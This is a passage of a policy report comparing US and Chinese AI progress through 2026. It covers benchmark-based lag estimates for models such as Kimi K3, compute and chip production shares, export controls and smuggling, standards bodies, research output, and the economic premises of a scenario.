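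### Kimi K3

Developers also publish their own results, usually on the day of release. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, with scores on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the release had "reset the AI race overnight".

Some outside tests supported Moonshot. Kimi K3 came first in Arena's votes on front-end code, which produces the visible part of a website. It scored 1,679 to Claude Fable 5's 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. The 48-point lead is larger than the American lead that Stanford HAI reported in March, though the two rankings cover different tasks. Kimi K3 also ranked third on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that emphasizes coding and work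 by AI agents.

Kimi K3 trailed American models on other tests. It solved only about 39% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath. The largest differences were in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models had to exploit 41 known flaws in browser software. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most severe outcome, while the leading American models did so for 20 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, and the leading American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and was clearly better than GLM-5.2.

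Moonshot's numbers could all be accurate and still give the wrong impression, because they showed where its model was strong. As scaling01 pointed out, 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agents, and none covered hacking, biology or very long documents. The earlier Chinese releases followed the same pattern. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI's private programming test found GLM-5.2 well behind the older Opus 4.6.

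The choice of index matters almost as much. scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was about one and a half months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index, or about six months when measured with trend lines. The essay *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* noted that the preliminary Epoch score fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. On this evidence, Kimi K3 had caught up in some kinds of coding but not in general.

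### From "about 3%" to months

In October, the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the American lead had fallen to about 3%, from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) linked the fall to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September. The estimate used scores from the benchmark LiveBench, where V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, according to 凤凰网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), a Chinese news report. Robert Lea, the analyst responsible for the estimate, cautioned that such rankings change.

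A percentage gap makes more sense for LiveBench than for Arena because LiveBench scores have a natural zero. But they also have a ceiling of 100, so the 3% gap has to shrink as both countries' models approach it, even if the weaker model remains just as many months behind. DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of 100 and Anthropic's fell 16.6 short, so DeepSeek's lost about 14% more points.

In CAISI's spring results, the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 depended heavily on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 3% behind on the high school mathematics test and 44% behind on PortBench.

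A gap of a few percent can also represent several months of progress if ratings rise slowly relative to their size. The best American rating on Arena rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, a 39-point gain takes about five months, so the "2.7%" gap is equivalent to a lag of about five months. This conversion is rough because it assumes steady progress, but it shows how a headline about near parity can be consistent with one about a lag of six to nine months.

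Estimates of the gap in months also still differ. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap was two to three months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) put it at up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* and cited US export controls among the causes.

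| Source | Published in 2026 | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | About 8 |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, nine benchmarks | About 6 |
| Clark, on UK tests | July | Open-weight models, hacking only | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | July | Kimi K3, Epoch index | 4.4 to 5.3, or 6 by trend |
| scaling01 | July | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | About 1.5 |
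| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's report | September | Chinese open-weight models | 4 |
| China Daily, quoting Zhang | October | Expert's judgment | 2 to 3 |
| Ahmed | November | Press analysis | Up to 9 |

Timing explains some of the spread in the estimates. The lag is shortest when a strong Chinese model comes out, then grows by a month each month until a better one appears. If no Chinese developer had improved on Kimi K3, its five-month lag in July would have grown to nearly ten months by early December. Chinese developers did release new models in the autumn, so the actual lag is probably shorter. The broad tests in the table fit a lag of about six months better than one of two or nine.

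All of these figures are backward-looking. It is harder to estimate how long China will need to reach today's American level. scaling01 extended the trend lines and estimated that in March 2027 Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. That would be a lag of 11 months, about twice the backward-looking lag.

### Which way the biases run

Training aimed at particular benchmarks raises scores more than it raises general ability. It favors the developers who do more of it, who aren't always Chinese. Critics accused Meta of tuning its Llama 4 model for leaderboards, which Meta disputed. But DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 both compared much less favorably with American models on CAISI's private programming test than on the public one. This suggests that public benchmarks currently make the gap look too small. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the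 private test may be harder in ways that expose a real weakness.

In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers or uses the stronger model to grade its own model's answers. Anthropic has reported several times that it traced distillation to Chinese companies, while the Chinese report on Bloomberg's estimate called the accusations groundless. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation helps. Any skills gained this way are real, so the test scores are not false. But the lag then understates how far behind Chinese developers would be without access to American models, and it might grow if American companies managed to block that access.

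Distillation may also make Chinese models uneven. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offered it as a possible explanation for the model's poor hacking results. Kimi K3 may have had fewer hacking answers to learn from because public American models refuse many such requests.

Unreleased models also make the American lead look smaller than it is. Anthropic employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 argued that American companies do more thorough safety testing before release, which could add about a month to the true lag, and that they were holding back their strongest models. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so only the difference between the two countries' release delays affects the comparison.

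A few biases instead favor the American models. For its hacking tests, CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the scores may overstate how useful the public versions are to an attacker. Most of the benchmarks are also American and in English. Yu Xiaohui, former head of a Chinese government research academy, said Chinese models can have an advantage in Chinese-language tasks, which these tests barely measure. A company in Shanghai choosing a model may find that the gap is less than six months, or that there is none.

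## Chips, standards, research and economic growth

China's AI models trail American ones, but China leads in AI research volume, factory robots and new electricity supply. The United States has far more computing power and private investment. The scenario's economic premise also looks doubtful, because China is very unlikely to become the world's largest economy by 2030 at market exchange rates.

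### Shares of computing power

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialized chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. The writer Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026 that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. Data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* support that ratio, showing that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Wang gave no source for his estimate, so it may not be independent of Epoch AI's data.

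Older counts of large chip clusters range more widely. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%, a ratio of five to one. Figures for March 2025 in *US vs China*, a website that compiles such data, give a ratio of nearly eight to one. The data covered only 10–20% of global cluster performance, so a few newly discovered sites could change the ratio. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautioned that the Chinese figures include only verified systems and should be treated as a minimum.

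Global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If American compute grew at that rate, a sevenfold gap means that the United States had China's current amount about 20 months ago. Chinese models are only about six months behind, which suggests that Chinese developers get more out of their chips, learn from American models, or use chips that these counts leave out. For example, Chinese companies can legally rent many chips in other countries, and counts by location include those chips in the host country's total.

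The gap in new production is much wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026 and Nvidia, its American rival, to make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. In peak processing power, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022, and Nvidia's would equal 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% of the two companies' combined processing power.

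Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. If it had to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. But Huawei's best chip probably costs about half as much as Nvidia's B300 and offers about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters for some of the work of running models.

China has plenty of electricity. Wang reported that it had added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, about ten times as much as the United States. But electricity cannot substitute for chips. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site.

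### Export controls since 2022

US export controls require a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to sell China chips above certain performance thresholds. The rules also cover many chips made abroad, because foreign factories depend on American technology. Separate controls on chipmaking machines and memory chips restrict what Huawei and its suppliers can produce.

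| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | It extends the controls to more chips |
| April 2025 | It requires licenses for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules |
| July 2025 | It lifts the H20 restriction, but China then limits H20 imports |
| January 2026 | It agrees to consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case |
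| August 2026 | China admits some H200s under its own import licenses |
| November 2026 | Nvidia says it is no longer shipping its Hopper chips, including the H200, to China |

The January 2026 rule allows exports only if they do not reduce the supply of chips to American customers, Chinese buyers screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). The rule also caps total shipments to China at half of equivalent shipments to American users, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

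Deliveries lagged behind approvals. Companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips, and by May the bureau had approved more than 879,000, all listed in its records as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July a US official said only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

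Some of the delay came from Beijing. China approved deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent individually and required each company to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them. At an assumed price of $27,000 per chip, those sales amount to about 90,000 chips, or a tenth of the number approved.

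The approvals were large enough to matter. An H200 has about the same peak processing power as an H100, so 879,000 H200s would roughly match Huawei's entire output for 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Opponents of export controls argue that they create a protected market for Huawei and that American companies will eventually lose their influence in China. Beijing's import limits weaken this argument somewhat, because they protect Huawei even when Washington permits sales. They also fit the scenario's description of a China that promotes its own industries, even when this leaves its AI developers short of chips.

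### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of China's AI compute.

Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. The first started with indictments and press reports of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents leaving legal supply chains. Analysts lowered this figure to account for false allegations and failed deliveries, then raised it to account for undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of sellers on China's gray market by the volume each probably sold. The median results were 530,000 and 700,000, which are reasonably close for such different methods.

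The weakest assumption is the detection rate, which Epoch AI put at anywhere from 10% to 80%. Trade records provide some separate support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

The smuggled chips equal about 3% of global compute. If China's 10% share excludes all of them, adding them would reduce the American advantage from about sevenfold to between fivefold and sixfold. A considerable number of chips have therefore evaded the controls, but not nearly enough to close the gap. The controls are also a binding rule with real but limited enforcement. US prosecutors have charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, but the official in charge of the controls called his enforcement unit overburdened, according to Legis1.

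### Technical standards

The scenario's one direct claim about Chinese technology policy is that China sets standards to suit its own development. Setting international standards is harder for China than setting domestic ones, which it can set without other countries' agreement. Since September 2025, for example, a compulsory national standard has specified how companies must label AI-generated content.

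The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has one member body per country. It runs an AI committee, SC 42, jointly with its counterpart for electrical technology. A new project needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and four or five of them must also supply experts. The experts write a draft, and countries comment on it. The final text passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. China has one vote, like every other member, so its influence depends mostly on supplying drafts, editors and experts.

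The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency whose members are governments, but companies can join and submit proposals. Most technical standards pass quickly if a specialist group agrees and nobody objects during a four-week comment period. The ITU must consult governments on standards with regulatory implications, and a single government can block these by opposing them at the final meeting.

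The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies had made every proposal to the ITU on surveillance technology, including facial recognition, in the previous three years, and that the ITU had approved about half. But the ITU did not adopt New IP, a redesign of the internet's basic protocol proposed by Huawei and its partners, after Western governments and engineers objected.

Leadership posts are weaker evidence. Chinese officials led the ITU from 2015 to 2022 and ISO from 2015 to 2017, but an American has headed the ITU since 2023. Counting posts can mislead, as in SC 42, where the American standards institute runs the secretariat but the first chair worked for Huawei when he took the job. China has led work on some of the committee's finished standards, including one from 2024 on the design of knowledge engineering systems.

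ISO and ITU standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The AI standards with the most legal force may be those that European bodies, in which China has no vote, are writing for the EU AI Act. Widely used products can also become standards in practice. Developers have built their work around Nvidia's CUDA software for years, and Huawei's equivalent is much less mature. China has real influence over AI standards, probably most in surveillance, but it does not control them.

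### Research and investment

China publishes more AI research than the United States, but American institutions produce more of the most influential work. The 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index credited China with about 23% of the world's AI papers from 2023. Of that year's 100 most cited papers, 50 had American contributors and 34 had Chinese ones. American institutions produced 40 notable models in 2024, compared with 15 from China.

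Private investment is far more unequal. In 2025 it was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to AI Index 2026 figures that *US vs China* reproduces. The 23-fold gap overstates the difference in total spending, because private investment excludes government funds and what large companies such as Alibaba spend on their own projects.

China is much further ahead in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's technology tracker. In the December 2025 update, China led in research on 66 of 74 technologies and the United States led in the other eight. In 2003–2007, the United States led in 60 of the 64 technologies covered by an earlier version of the tracker. For each technology, the institute takes the most cited 10% of papers from the past five years and divides the credit among countries according to where the authors work.

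The tracker measures published research, which may predict future strength but can differ greatly from what a country's companies can make. In 2024 it ranked China first in research on designing and manufacturing advanced chips, yet Huawei's best AI chip in 2026 has about half the processing power of an H100. Citations may also favor countries whose researchers often cite one another. The tracker misses most unpublished corporate work too, which is a serious gap in AI because leading American developers keep many of their methods secret.

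### Cost, open models and industrial use

Chinese developers may be competing toward different goals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes them as "racing along other axes of progress" because of industry constraints and government priorities. A developer with few chips has good reason to make models that need little computing power to run. Releasing them as open-weight models also lets other companies supply that power. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes growing use of such models and reports that Chinese chips have begun to run popular ones.

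The Chinese government has also emphasized AI in manufacturing. Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world total, while US factories installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. This is strong evidence of automation but weaker evidence of AI use, because many industrial robots follow fixed programs.

Chinese AI models are widely used but have not yet produced comparable revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. Low prices and free downloads help explain this, and low revenue makes it harder to pay for chips and researchers. Wang used to think China was better placed in the long run because it would have almost every advantage if it solved its chip shortage. He changed his mind over the past year, partly because the compute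 gap kept widening and partly because China's economy was weak.

### The economic premise

The scenario has North America and Europe entering a slump like Japan's in the 1990s, when growth averaged a little over 1% a year. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in January 2026 that the euro area had grown 1.4% in 2025, close to that pace, but that the United States had grown 2.1% and China 5.0%. The scenario places the slump around the late 2020s, so it could still happen.

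Whether China has the larger economy depends on how economists convert yuan into dollars. Market exchange rates show what each economy's output is worth on world markets. Purchasing power parity adjusts for the fact that many goods and services cost less in China. The IMF's October 2025 estimates for that year were:

| Method | United States | China | China relative to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
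| Market exchange rates | $30.6 trillion | $19.4 trillion | 63% |
| Purchasing power parity | $30.6 trillion | $41.0 trillion | 134% |

At market exchange rates, China's economy has been shrinking relative to the American one. It was about three-quarters as large in 2021, before a weaker yuan and higher American inflation widened the gap. If both economies kept growing at their 2025 rates and relative prices and exchange rates stayed the same, China's would catch up around 2041. For it to catch up by 2030, the yuan's inflation-adjusted value would also have to rise by about 37%. When the National Intelligence Council was writing, forecasters commonly expected China to overtake the United States around 2030. In December 2020, the Centre for Economics and Business Research, a British consultancy, predicted that it would do so in 2028.

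The National Intelligence Council's explanation for Chinese growth in the scenario also looks weak. The council credits domestic demand, but Wang described an economy with high unemployment and weak consumption, where exports were about the only success.

Purchasing power parity is the better measure of how many engineers, buildings and power plants China can afford at home. Market exchange rates matter more for what it must buy abroad, including advanced chips.
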